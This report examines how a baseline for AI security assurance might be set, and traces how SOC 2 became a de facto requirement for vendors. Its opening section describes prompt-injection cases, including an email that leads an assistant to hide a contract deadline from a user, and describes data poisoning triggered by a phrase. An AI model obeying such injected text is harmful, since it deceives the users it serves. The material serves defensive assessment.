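# Market demand, formal standards and the baseline for AI security assurance

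## What is AI security assurance, and who could set its baseline?

AI security assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the seller, that an AI system's protections exist and work. Buyers want it before they connect an AI system to their data, and insurers want it before they cover the damage the system might do. No single form of proof yet satisfies all of them. The baseline is the minimum proof a seller normally needs to get the contract, the insurance or the legal right to sell.

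Suppose a retail bank wants to buy an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The agent will read customers' emails, look up disputed payments and issue refunds. The bank's security team asks the vendor to prove that the agent is safe to connect. With ordinary software, the team knows what to ask: who can log in to the servers, how quickly the vendor patches them, whether it encrypts customer data, and who approves changes to the code. A vendor could answer all of these questions well and still sell an agent that issues a refund to anyone who words the request the right way.

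### What an ordinary software review misses

Those "right words" are a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads. A large language model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from the material it is meant to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely fixed that problem by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. David C thinks language models may never have an equivalent fix, and advises developers to limit the harm a successful injection can do.

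*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. One scenario is close to the bank's case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message in the inbox instructs the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees nothing wrong with the summary. Competitors could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a rate of one success in 200 offers little reassurance, because an attacker can make each attempt by sending one email.

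Data poisoning is harder to notice. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard on AI security, defines it as putting malicious data into a training set to compromise how the system performs or behaves. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, an attacker can make the system's behavior change for one specially crafted input. The bank's agent might then handle thousands of complaints correctly and misbehave only when an email contains a phrase the attacker chose. A reviewer reading the code would find nothing wrong.

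A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Their theft is a different kind of loss because whoever copies them can run the model in private and rehearse attacks on it without the vendor noticing.

An agent can also have too much authority. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre counts an organisation as higher risk if it lets an agent delete records, make purchases or change permissions without human approval. David C relays a stricter rule, under which a model that reads text from an outside party should have its privileges reduced to that party's own. Taken literally, this rules out the bank's purchase of the agent, since anyone can write to a customer-service address and the agent can move money. The bank will have to settle for a looser rule, and it needs to know exactly what that rule is.

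NIST, the US standards institute, has published a far longer taxonomy of attacks, but these four are enough to show why the security team needs more than its old questionnaire.

### Controls, standards and the people who check them

Suppose the vendor caps each refund at $100, sends money only to the card that made the original payment, and has a person approve anything unusual. Each of these is a control, meaning a specific safeguard that an assessor can check. NIST's glossary entry for *security control* covers safeguards for both a system and the organisation around it, so a staff rule about who may raise the $100 limit is also a control.

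Security teams seldom write controls from scratch, and NIST maintains a large catalogue of them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how an organisation can adapt that catalogue to AI through an "overlay". The organisation selects the controls that apply, modifies them for the risks of AI, adds guidance and sets any values the catalogue leaves open, such as the size of the refund cap. The project proposes separate overlays for single agents and for several agents working together. NIST's glossary entry *baseline* uses the word differently from the bank, to mean a predefined set of controls. The bank's baseline concerns proof that controls are in place, which a vendor could lack even if it had every control on NIST's list.

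A framework is an organised set of goals and practices, often without a pass mark. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the usual American example. A company can announce that it follows a framework without anyone checking, though an assessor may also use one to evaluate the company. The AICPA (2025), the American accountants' institute, explained in a letter to the White House that before using a framework this way, an accountant must judge whether it is relevant, unbiased, measurable and complete. "The agent cannot pay more than $100 without approval" would be easier to measure than "The agent behaves responsibly", which would not meet the measurability requirement.

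Electropedia's *standard* (2013) gives the official definition of a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. That describes formal standards, such as those of ISO, ETSI or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Companies, consortia and professional associations also write requirements that they call standards, which are known as private standards. The difference usually matters a good deal to regulators, but may matter very little to buyers.

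None of these documents proves anything about the bank's agent until someone checks the agent, or its maker, against it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies such checks by who performs them. The vendor is the first party, anyone with a user's interest is the second, and a third party is independent of the vendor and has no such interest. An outside consultant who works under the vendor's direction counts as the first party, because the classification depends on who controls the work.

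| Form of proof | Who checks | What the bank receives | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vendor | The vendor's own word | Nobody |
| Buyer's review | The bank, or someone acting for it | Its own findings | The bank's auditors and regulators |
| Attestation | An independent licensed accountant | A report with an opinion on what the vendor says about its controls | Licensing boards, and an outside reviewer every three years |
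| Certification | An independent certification body | A statement that the vendor or product meets a standard | An accreditation body, if the certifier has sought accreditation |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Confirmation that the certifier is competent and impartial | Other accreditation bodies |

In the table, "attestation" has the narrow meaning that accountants give it. ISO/IEC uses the word more broadly for any formal statement that something meets its requirements, which makes certification one kind of attestation. The narrow meaning matters more to the bank because the document American software vendors most often provide is a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that this process does not result in a certificate, although vendors often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

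Accreditation gives the bank a reason to believe the certifier. For example, ANAB, a US accreditation body, first accredited a certifier for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, in September 2024, and accredited Sensiba, an American audit firm, the following May. Sensiba can now certify AI companies, and ANAB vouches for Sensiba. Accreditation bodies in turn assess one another through an international association. For years that was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). According to a notice now on IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), the forum closed on 1 January 2026, and the notice directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

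The chain still has gaps for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and judged the quality of their services unclear. People could earn certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Assurance firms also complained that the companies they examine withhold information about their systems, sometimes because they fear that sharing it would create a security risk.

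### A well-run company and a well-behaved agent

If the vendor produces an accredited ISO 42001 certificate, the bank learns that the vendor's management has policies for AI, assigns responsibility and reviews its risks, but learns much less about what the agent will do with a hostile email.

In an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, Tim McGarr of BSI, the British standards and certification company, said that testing covers products and certification covers the organisation. This is a fair description of BSI's AI business but too simple as a definition, since certifiers can certify products as well. The underlying distinction is still real, and not many methods cover both sides. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reviewed the resources for evaluating AI and found few that address both the process of building a system and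 the outcomes it produces.

A company can collect both kinds of evidence. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had earned AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents, after more than 900 technical tests, some of them prompt injection attacks. The firm already held an ISO 42001 certificate, which concerned how it governs AI. The AIUC-1 certificate included evidence of what the platform did under attack.

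Testing of this kind depends on tooling, the products and open-source software that test or protect AI systems. Red-teaming scanners send many hostile prompts to a system and record which ones succeed. Dziemian and colleagues released the software behind their competition so that others can run their own attacks in it. Other tools protect a system by filtering what goes into a model and what comes out. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request, and warns buyers off any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Tooling produces evidence, which is not yet assurance. If the vendor runs a scanner on its own agent and sends the bank the results, the bank is still relying on the vendor's own declaration, even though it includes test figures.

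Test results also go out of date quickly. The vendor may replace the model next month, and attackers change their methods. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have broken defences whose makers had reported no successful attacks. A management certificate goes out of date more slowly, partly because it gives less assurance about any particular email.

### Who can make a requirement bind

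Somebody has to be able to require whatever proof the bank prefers. A standard alone does not make that proof mandatory. Mississippi State University Libraries' *Standards Research Guide* describes standards as voluntary agreements, and ISO/IEC notes that the assurance provided by a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

The bank can act most directly, by refusing to sign. It can require the proof it wants in the contract, along with a right to leave if the proof lapses. Such a contract binds one vendor to one customer, but a vendor that gets the same demand from fifty customers will treat it much like a law. Government departments can set the same terms when they buy software.

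Insurers can influence AI security through price and terms. *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that commercial insurers increasingly consider a business's use of AI when they set premiums and coverage. An insurer can also exclude AI losses, or cover them only after its own inspection. Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage* describes an underwriter that uses more than 2,000 data points to judge governance, compliance and responsible use before it covers AI mistakes. Some insurers are considering the bank's exact problem. Brit's *Can a Single Email Take Over Your AI Mailbox?* gives the answer "potentially, yes".

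Auditors cannot force a vendor to act, but they can withhold a clean opinion, which is close to a veto once buyers insist on having one. Private consortia and professional bodies decide what their own certificates require and who may issue them. Some also control access to a network or a payment system. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium for secure log-ins, calls for shared standards to prove that a human authorised an agent's purchase. These groups overlap. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 has joined with the company behind AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) described that company at its launch as building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents.

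Standards bodies have authority mainly over one another. When ETSI adopted its AI security standard on 8 December 2025, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The deadline did not apply to vendors. To bind them, a legislature has to attach fines or a sales ban to a duty. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, a class that may well exclude a refund agent. The Act sets the duties in broad terms and relies on formal standards for the technical detail.

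Courts get involved last, after the money is gone. If the bank sues, a judge may have to decide whether the vendor took reasonable care, and one way to measure that is to look at what other vendors commonly do. A certificate that started as a sales document can therefore gain some legal weight, though only case by case and years later.

### Three candidate answers

*Buyers set the baseline.* A bank can demand proof in this month's contract, without waiting for a committee or a parliament. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, Melissa Robertson observes that most organisations already rely on SOC reports and that major players now want the same level of assurance for AI.

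*Formal standards and law set it.* A law applies to every vendor in its scope, including those whose customers never ask about security, and a formal standard gives assessors in different countries one text to check against. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, already covers poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

*Buyers choose a baseline first, and formal bodies later adopt or replace it.* Buyers need a baseline before experts agree on one, but the UK government warns that certifying assurance methods too early may suggest a consensus that does not exist. Formal bodies also tend to build on what companies already do. For example, ETSI drew on existing good practice for its standard, and its references include security documents from Google, Amazon, Cisco and Nvidia.

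## How did SOC 2 become mandatory without a law?

No general law requires a software company to get a SOC 2 report, but companies that sell to large businesses often get one because customers ask for it before signing. SOC 2 is therefore the main precedent for buyers setting a security baseline on their own. The precedent is not entirely market-driven, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act got American companies used to asking vendors for an accountant's report, and the practice continued beyond its original purpose.

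### A report written for other auditors

By the early 1990s many companies were paying outside firms to process their data. Each customer's auditor needed to know whether the figures coming back were reliable, and the obvious way to find out was to visit the vendor. According to the magazine CFO, vendors did not want auditors from different clients making continual trips to their premises. In 1992 AICPA responded with Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70. The vendor hired one accountant to examine its controls and gave the report to all its customers, who passed it to their own auditors. SAS 70's original text, *Reports on the processing of transactions by service organizations* (1992), is guidance for the auditors who write such reports and the auditors who rely on them, not for security teams choosing a supplier.

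Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) gives the example of a health insurer that pays another company to process claims. The insurer uses the processor's data to record claims expense in its accounts. The insurer is still responsible for that number, so its auditor needs evidence about the processor's controls.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made this evidence much more important. It required public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and their auditors to attest to the assessment. The Act gave no guidance on auditing an outside vendor's controls, and CFO reported that SAS 70 became the de facto guideline. Some customers required a SAS 70 audit in their service agreements, so their vendors had to get one to do business with them, even though the legal duty fell on the customer.

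Customers then began to read the reports as proof of security, an understandable mistake because amendments in 2001 had extended SAS 70 to technology services such as hosting. But the auditor reviewed only the controls the vendor considered relevant. A vendor with poor encryption could leave encryption out and still receive a clean report. Everett Johnson, then president of the Information Systems Audit and Control Association (ISACA), told CFO that some technology staff wrongly thought SAS 70 affirmed privacy and security.

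An article excerpted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* (2006) describes companies using SAS 70 as a "security rubber stamp". One consultant knew of customers who filed the reports without reading them. Vendors said customers increasingly asked for SAS 70, often instead of ISO 17799, which, unlike SAS 70, was a security standard. Buyers probably preferred SAS 70 because their finance departments already asked for it and many vendors already had it.

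Cloud computing made the misuse harder to ignore. Google had its office software audited under SAS 70 every year from 2008. *Security First* (Feigenbaum, 2011), Google's announcement of the audit that replaced SAS 70, presented such audits to customers as assurance that their data was protected.

In the summer of 2010, the research firm Gartner attacked the practice in an announcement carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010). Its analyst Jay Heiser said that vendors who call themselves "SAS 70 certified" show "either ignorance or deception". In his view, a customer could conclude from a report only that the vendor performed the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate. Gartner accepted that a full SAS 70 audit gave a very high degree of assurance about those controls. It predicted that by 2012 no cloud customer would accept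 SAS 70 alone.

Auditors mostly agreed about the misuse but objected to the blame. Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits, wrote in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* that the standard worked for its intended purpose and that its flexibility was a strength. He also complained that customers were suddenly asking vendors which "controls standard" their SAS 70 audit was based on, and explained that the question made no sense under SAS 70. These customers were asking for a fixed list of controls, which was reasonable because they could not easily compare vendors that each picked their own.

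### What AICPA built in its place

Judith Sherinsky, a technical manager at AICPA, conceded in the Journal of Accountancy in August 2010 that many accountants had used SAS 70 to report on matters it did not cover, such as customer privacy. AICPA had just issued a replacement, Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 16 (SSAE 16), but that too dealt only with controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. A separate task force was writing a guide for security and related subjects, partly because of demand from cloud customers. Sherinsky expected it in early 2011.

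JD Supra gives the guide's date as 1 May 2011, and *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011), a post from that month by Schellman's audit firm, dates its release to "this past week". AICPA now had three types of report under the name Service Organization Controls. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial statements. SOC 2 covers the security, availability and processing integrity of a vendor's system, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in it. SOC 3 is a short version of SOC 2 that a vendor can publish.

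AICPA's documents show that SOC 2 dates from 2011 and that its criteria are older, although some histories date SOC 2 earlier. Compass IT Compliance's *A Detailed History of SOC 2 Compliance* puts its start in 2010 and the development of its criteria shortly afterwards. SSAE 16 dates from 2010, but the SOC 2 guide was still unfinished that August. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025), whose panelists included the current and former chairs of AICPA's working group, traces the criteria to WebTrust (1997), which covered online commerce, and SysTrust (1999), which covered reliable systems. AICPA merged the two in 2003.

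The criteria were available for eight years before SOC 2, and in 2010 Gartner was still recommending that buyers evaluate WebTrust and SysTrust as alternatives. Schellman's firm described the new report as a hybrid of SysTrust's scope and SOC 1's format. In other words, AICPA put its existing criteria into the kind of document that purchasing departments already requested. Suitable criteria had plainly not been enough on their own, but the format cannot explain all of SOC 2's success, because cloud computing was growing quickly in the same years.

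### How an examination works

Suppose a company with thirty employees stores signed loan documents for banks, and a bank asks it for a SOC 2 report. The company's managers first decide which service the report will cover. Chris Halterman, who chaired the task force behind SOC 2, explains in *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) that a "system" includes people, procedures and data as well as hardware and software. If the company also runs an older product on separate servers, it can leave that product out of the report.

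The managers then choose among the five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). They write a description of the system and its controls, and sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. SAS 70 had not required a written assertion. By signing it, management formally makes the claims in the report, and the accountant gives an opinion on them.

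SOC 2 auditors assess a company against the Trust Services Criteria. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) takes 17 of its criteria from COSO, a general framework for internal control that companies also use for financial reporting. These cover, for example, how a company assesses risk and monitors its controls. Further criteria cover access to systems, day-to-day operations, changes to software, and risks from disruptions and vendors. Together, these "common criteria" are sufficient for the security category, while each of the other categories adds some of its own.

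If the loan-document company chooses a category, it normally has to meet every criterion in it, except those that cannot apply. For example, a company that never collects personal information directly from people can skip the criterion on how to collect it. Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", which are suggestions about what a good control might address. The auditor does not have to assess each point.

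Many of the criteria require controls to be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the system's requirements and the company's commitments to its customers. If the loan-document company promises to restore service within four hours, it needs stronger backups than a competitor that promises three days, but both could get clean reports. The AICPA states that the availability category sets no minimum level of performance.

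An auditor, who must belong to an independent accounting firm, then tests the company's controls. If the company says it cancels a departing employee's access within a day, the auditor might check when accounts closed for a sample of people who left. A large vendor has many such controls. The academic study *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) describes Ernst & Young's examination of 92 controls at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, covering matters such as encrypted data transfers and software development.

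How much the auditor tests depends on the type of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of one date. A control judged suitable could still fail the following week. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results. A bank can see that, say, two of 25 departing employees kept their access too long, and decide whether that matters. In 2011 Halterman wrote that there was no generally accepted minimum period. The audit firm Linford & Co allows six months for controls to operate, and tells companies that want to skip Type 1 to plan on at least nine months in total.

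| Matter | What the seller decides | What the professional rules fix |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which services and systems the report covers | The description must fairly present what exists |
| Subject | Which of the five categories to include | All applicable criteria in a chosen category |
| Controls | Which safeguards to use for each criterion | The controls must be suitable for meeting it |
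| Strictness | What it promises its customers | The auditor judges the controls against those promises |
| Timing | Type 1 or Type 2, and the period | A Type 2 report must list the tests and results |
| Auditor | Which accounting firm to hire | The firm must be licensed and independent |

Buyers seem to have filled some of the gaps in the right-hand column. AICPA does not require a SOC 2 report to include the security category, according to a list of answers it published in November 2020. But *The evolution of SOC reporting*, by the accounting and advisory firm CBIZ, found the category in all 73 reports it studied for 2024. Confidentiality appeared in 64.4% of them, up from 34% in a sample of 38 the year before. The samples are small, but a vendor would have trouble explaining the purpose of a report that left out security.

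### How the demand spread

Cloud computing recreated the problem that SAS 70 had solved, this time with far more customers. Schoenfeld gives the example of Capital One, a bank that stores checking account balances with Amazon Web Services. The bank and its auditor need to know that Amazon protects the data, but letting every customer inspect its systems would seriously disrupt Amazon, so it pays for one examination and gives customers the report.

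Other organisations encouraged buyers to expect a SOC 2 report. In February 2013 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit promoting good security practice, endorsed AICPA's framework for judging cloud providers, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Cloud Computing Controls Endorsed by Security Group* (2013). ISACA, whose president had warned against reading too much into SAS 70, joined AICPA in publishing a guide for people who use SOC 2 reports, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *ISACA and AICPA issue SOC 2 user guide*. Neither organisation could force vendors to get a report, but their support could give purchasing managers a respectable reason to ask for one.

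Customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report in a questionnaire or a request for proposals. In the experience of Aaron Puckett, an executive at a managed services company, vendors without a report get more questionnaires and longer reviews, and their sales staff spend time supplying evidence that an audit could have provided once (Underhill, 2026, *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*). This gives vendors a reason to get a report even if no customer insists on one.

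Schellman's *The Rise of SOC 2*, a survey of the audit firm's own clients, suggests why companies sought the examination. It is undated but uses the criteria's pre-2017 name. Of the respondents, 45% said they had undergone an examination because clients asked, and another 45% said they did it to stay competitive. Even among these companies, which had chosen to pay for SOC 2, only 10% named an internal initiative. Ninety percent of those surveyed had a SOC 2 examination or planned one, but that figure doesn't measure wider adoption because the firm was asking its own customers.

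Companies with a report may then ask their suppliers for one. Shrav Mehta, the head of Secureframe, which sells software for preparing SOC 2 examinations, calls this a "network effect" in Sacra's *SOC 2 Procurement Chain Reaction*. Mehta's company profits from the effect, but people with less to sell have described examples of it. In *experience and/or resources relating to SOC 2 compliance process?*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Fly.io, someone at a start-up wrote that prospective customers wanted a SOC 2 Type 2 report before closing a deal. The start-up kept its customers' data with Fly.io, so it asked how Fly.io's security would look to those customers and to an auditor. A member of Fly.io's staff replied that the company had no report yet, and that the timing would depend a lot on "whether customers drag us into it", which the writer considered the rational reason to get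 one.

The chain is weaker than Mehta's phrase suggests. In Schellman's survey, only 62% of the companies that had or planned a SOC 2 examination would require one of their partners.

Automation made it practical for small suppliers to get a SOC 2 report. Vanta and Drata sell software that connects to the services a company already uses. Sacra's *SOC 2 as Startup Revenue Lever* describes how a founder links Vanta to the company's cloud account, email, code storage and laptops, sees which controls are missing, and gives the auditor live evidence instead of the dozens of screenshots they might have sent before. Dozens of companies now sell such tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Most are not accounting firms and cannot issue the report, so some send their customers to accountants who can. As the title suggests, accountants worry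 that the speed harms quality.

Accounts differ on whether the tools caused the demand. The security executive Lenny Zeltser thinks adoption accelerated once Vanta and Drata made SOC 2 affordable for more companies. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, he says the report is now the baseline expectation for online software sold to large businesses. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* puts the demand before the tools. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Start-ups would not have bought the software without customers to satisfy, and once a report became cheaper, a bank could require one from ten-person suppliers without excluding them all.

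How much cheaper it became is hard to say, because most of the claims come from companies selling the tools. The best independent cost figure is for large companies. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* finds that SOC audits are associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees at companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American public companies. A thirty-person start-up could not have paid that much, and presumably was not charged it.

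### What "mandatory" means here

Linford & Co tells clients that SOC 2 is not a legal requirement like taxes. It becomes mandatory when a customer puts it in the contract. A seller that refuses may lose the sale, but refusing can be sensible for a small company if only one customer asks for SOC 2. Linford & Co notes that the revenue from the clients who ask may not cover the expense.

Underhill reports that vendors without SOC 2 can still win large customers in 2026, though it takes longer. Some buyers turn away a seller without it, while others make the seller answer many questions. SOC 2 therefore meets this report's definition of a baseline somewhat loosely.

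Financial law still contributes indirectly to the demand for SOC audits. *AS 2601*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, continues to guide auditors whose clients rely on outside firms to process transactions. Schoenfeld notes that some customers might be unable to get a clean opinion on their own accounts unless a vendor has a SOC audit, though this pressure applies mainly to SOC 1. Schoenfeld also says some government customers may be under rules that require SOC audits from vendors. The ordinary SOC 2 report that a software company sends to a customer's security team is required mainly by contract.

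### How long it took

SOC 2 took roughly nine years to go from a published guide to a normal expectation. The start date, May 2011, is firm, but the end date is a judgment based mainly on *The SOC2 starting seven* (2020), which the security consultants Latacora wrote for start-ups. In March 2020 Latacora told founders who planned to sell to big companies that they would eventually meet clients "demanding a SOC2 report to close a sale", and wrote as if readers already knew this and were worried about it.

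Other evidence supports both earlier and later dates. Client requests were already a leading motive in Schellman's survey, which suggests that parts of the market had reached this point before 2017. But Journal of Accountancy's *New opportunities for firms in SOC reporting* still called the service "relatively new" in November 2019, and Underhill describes SOC 2 becoming common in requests for proposals over the several years before 2026. Anything from six to twelve years would fit. The length also depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from AICPA's merged criteria of 2003 to Latacora's guide gives about 17 years.

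A separate delay came from the standard-setter, the AICPA. Buyers were already using SAS 70 as a rubber stamp for security in December 2006, but the AICPA didn't publish a report designed for security assurance until about four and a half years later. In the meantime, buyers used SAS 70 as a rough baseline even though it didn't measure security.

None of this measures demand. The best independent data on adoption comes from Schoenfeld, who checked the websites of S&P 500 companies as of mid-2019 and asked the investor relations departments of those that published no report. About 29% had a SOC audit. That figure combines SOC 1 with SOC 2, and it counts companies that have reports, not buyers who refuse vendors without them. It is also lower than it would be for cloud companies alone, because the index includes firms, such as mining companies, that handle little customer data. No independent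 survey of buyers' refusals appears to exist. Boritz and colleagues observed in 2025 that academic research on SOC 2 was rare, even though many companies pay for it.

### Conditions that may not recur

AICPA could rely on licensed accountants in the United States to perform the examinations. They already had rules on independence and state boards that could discipline them. Halterman expected auditors with experience of SAS 70 to be well prepared for SOC 2. Some already worked for the vendors, as Ernst & Young does for both Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Accounting firms also already reviewed one another's work, and AICPA now uses these reviews to look for poor SOC 2 examinations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Anyone who starts a certificate without such a profession has to recruit assessors and persuade buyers to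 trust them.

AICPA also had unusual control over the product. It owned the criteria, wrote the guide and set the professional standards for the work, which only accountants could do. Under its rules, criteria from a committee it has designated are suitable by definition, so nobody had to argue that accountants could use them. This helps explain how a guide still in draft in August 2010 was on sale in May 2011.

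Buyers were used to asking for an accountant's report because Sarbanes-Oxley had made such reports familiar in outsourcing, and SOC 2 could take SAS 70's place in contracts and questionnaires. Without that history, the AICPA would have had to persuade buyers to want a report before it could persuade vendors to pay for one. WebTrust and SysTrust suggest that this might have been slow.

The subject matter was fairly stable too. AICPA issued the current criteria in 2017, and EY (2022) noted that a 2022 revision changed only the points of focus. Most software companies handle employee departures and code changes in much the same way, and a tool like Vanta can collect much of the evidence from account settings. Willison (2022) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who described SOC 2 as being about the security of the company, not its products. An AI agent's behaviour under attack is a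 matter of product security and is much less settled.

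## Why do buyers settle on one certificate, and how much security does it prove?

A company buying software can try its features before paying, but it usually cannot see how well the seller protects customers' data. The seller knows far more and has a reason to describe its security favourably. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970. Their models explain fairly well why buyers want a certificate and tend to want the same one, but give much less reason to expect that certificate to be good.

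### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof used second-hand cars as his main example in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so if both could see the quality, every car would be worth trading. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.5, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls to 0.25, worth 0.375 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less than that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

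Unlike car owners, software companies choose their own quality. If buyers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the careful company's spending on security earns it nothing. It will probably stay in business but cut that spending, so the market keeps working, but the software sold in it is badly protected.

Akerlof's remedies of guarantees, brand names and licensing do little for a software start-up. A company with thirty employees can guarantee its security, but it could not pay for a large breach. It has no famous brand, and governments do not generally license software companies. It can instead rely on an outside examiner's reputation, provided buyers believe that the examiner turns bad companies away.

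*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly credential can separate good sellers from bad ones. In its example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The others don't, because it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. Employers can therefore trust the credential even if the education taught nobody anything. If employers asked for less than 1 unit, everyone would get it, and employers couldn't use it to tell the workers apart.

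The same reasoning applies to a SOC 2 report. Suppose a report earns a company an extra $70,000 a year (all figures here are invented). A careful company pays $40,000 for the audit and the paperwork. A careless company would also have to pay $60,000 to repair its controls, for a total of $100,000, so it goes without a report. Buyers can then treat the report as a sign of a careful company. The signal depends on that extra $60,000, which the careless company has to spend only if the auditor checks whether the controls work. With a lax auditor, it can skip the repairs and get the report for $40,000.

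Now suppose that more buyers insist on the report, and having one becomes worth $120,000. The careless company will buy one even from a strict auditor. Buyers may still benefit, because a strict auditor will make the company do the repairs first. But they can no longer tell from the report which companies were careful to begin with. Once a certificate becomes the baseline, most of its value has to come from the changes that assessors force companies to make.

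### Why one report wins

A seller's costs help explain why buyers converge on one report. In an illustrative example, a report costs the seller $60,000 a year. Each buyer that accepts it skips a separate security review, which would have cost the seller $2,400 in staff time. The seller recovers the cost of the report when 25 buyers accept it. If automation cuts that cost to $20,000, nine buyers are enough.

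| Buyers that accept the report | Seller's yearly saving | Net result if the report costs $60,000 | Net result if it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $19,200 | –$40,800 | –$800 |
| 9 | $21,600 | –$38,400 | +$1,600 |
| 10 | $24,000 | –$36,000 | +$4,000 |
| 25 | $60,000 | $0 | +$40,000 |
| 30 | $72,000 | +$12,000 | +$52,000 |

Suppose a seller has 40 buyers. Thirty accept a mediocre report, and the other ten accept only a better one. Either report costs $60,000. The mediocre report saves the seller $72,000 and the better one saves $24,000, so the seller gets the mediocre one. The ten buyers must then review the seller themselves or accept the existing report. Each one that accepts the mediocre report makes it more valuable and the better one harder to justify. This can happen without anyone asking which report measures security better.

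An even split between two reports can leave everyone worse off than agreement on one. If 30 buyers divide equally, each report would save the seller $36,000, which is less than it costs, so the seller gets neither. A single report accepted by all 30 would leave the seller $12,000 better off.

Cheaper audits weaken the tendency to settle on one certificate. At $20,000, even a seller that already holds the mediocre report would find the better one worth getting for ten buyers. The automation that makes the common report affordable therefore also makes a second one affordable. A certificate that requires hundreds of live attacks on a product may never become that cheap.

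The example is conservative because it counts only staff time. A single buyer with a $100,000 contract can justify the cost if it refuses any seller without the report. But a report rarely removes all of the work. SOC 2 reports usually list controls that the customer has to run, such as removing its own former employees from the service. CBIZ found an average of 8.9 such controls in the SOC 2 reports it studied, and advises readers to ask questions if a report has none.

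Buyers have their own reasons to accept the same certificate as other buyers. A purchasing manager who accepts the usual report is unlikely to be blamed for a breach, but one who accepts an unfamiliar certificate might be. Neither the manager nor the seller has much reason to consider the harm to outsiders whose data leaks.

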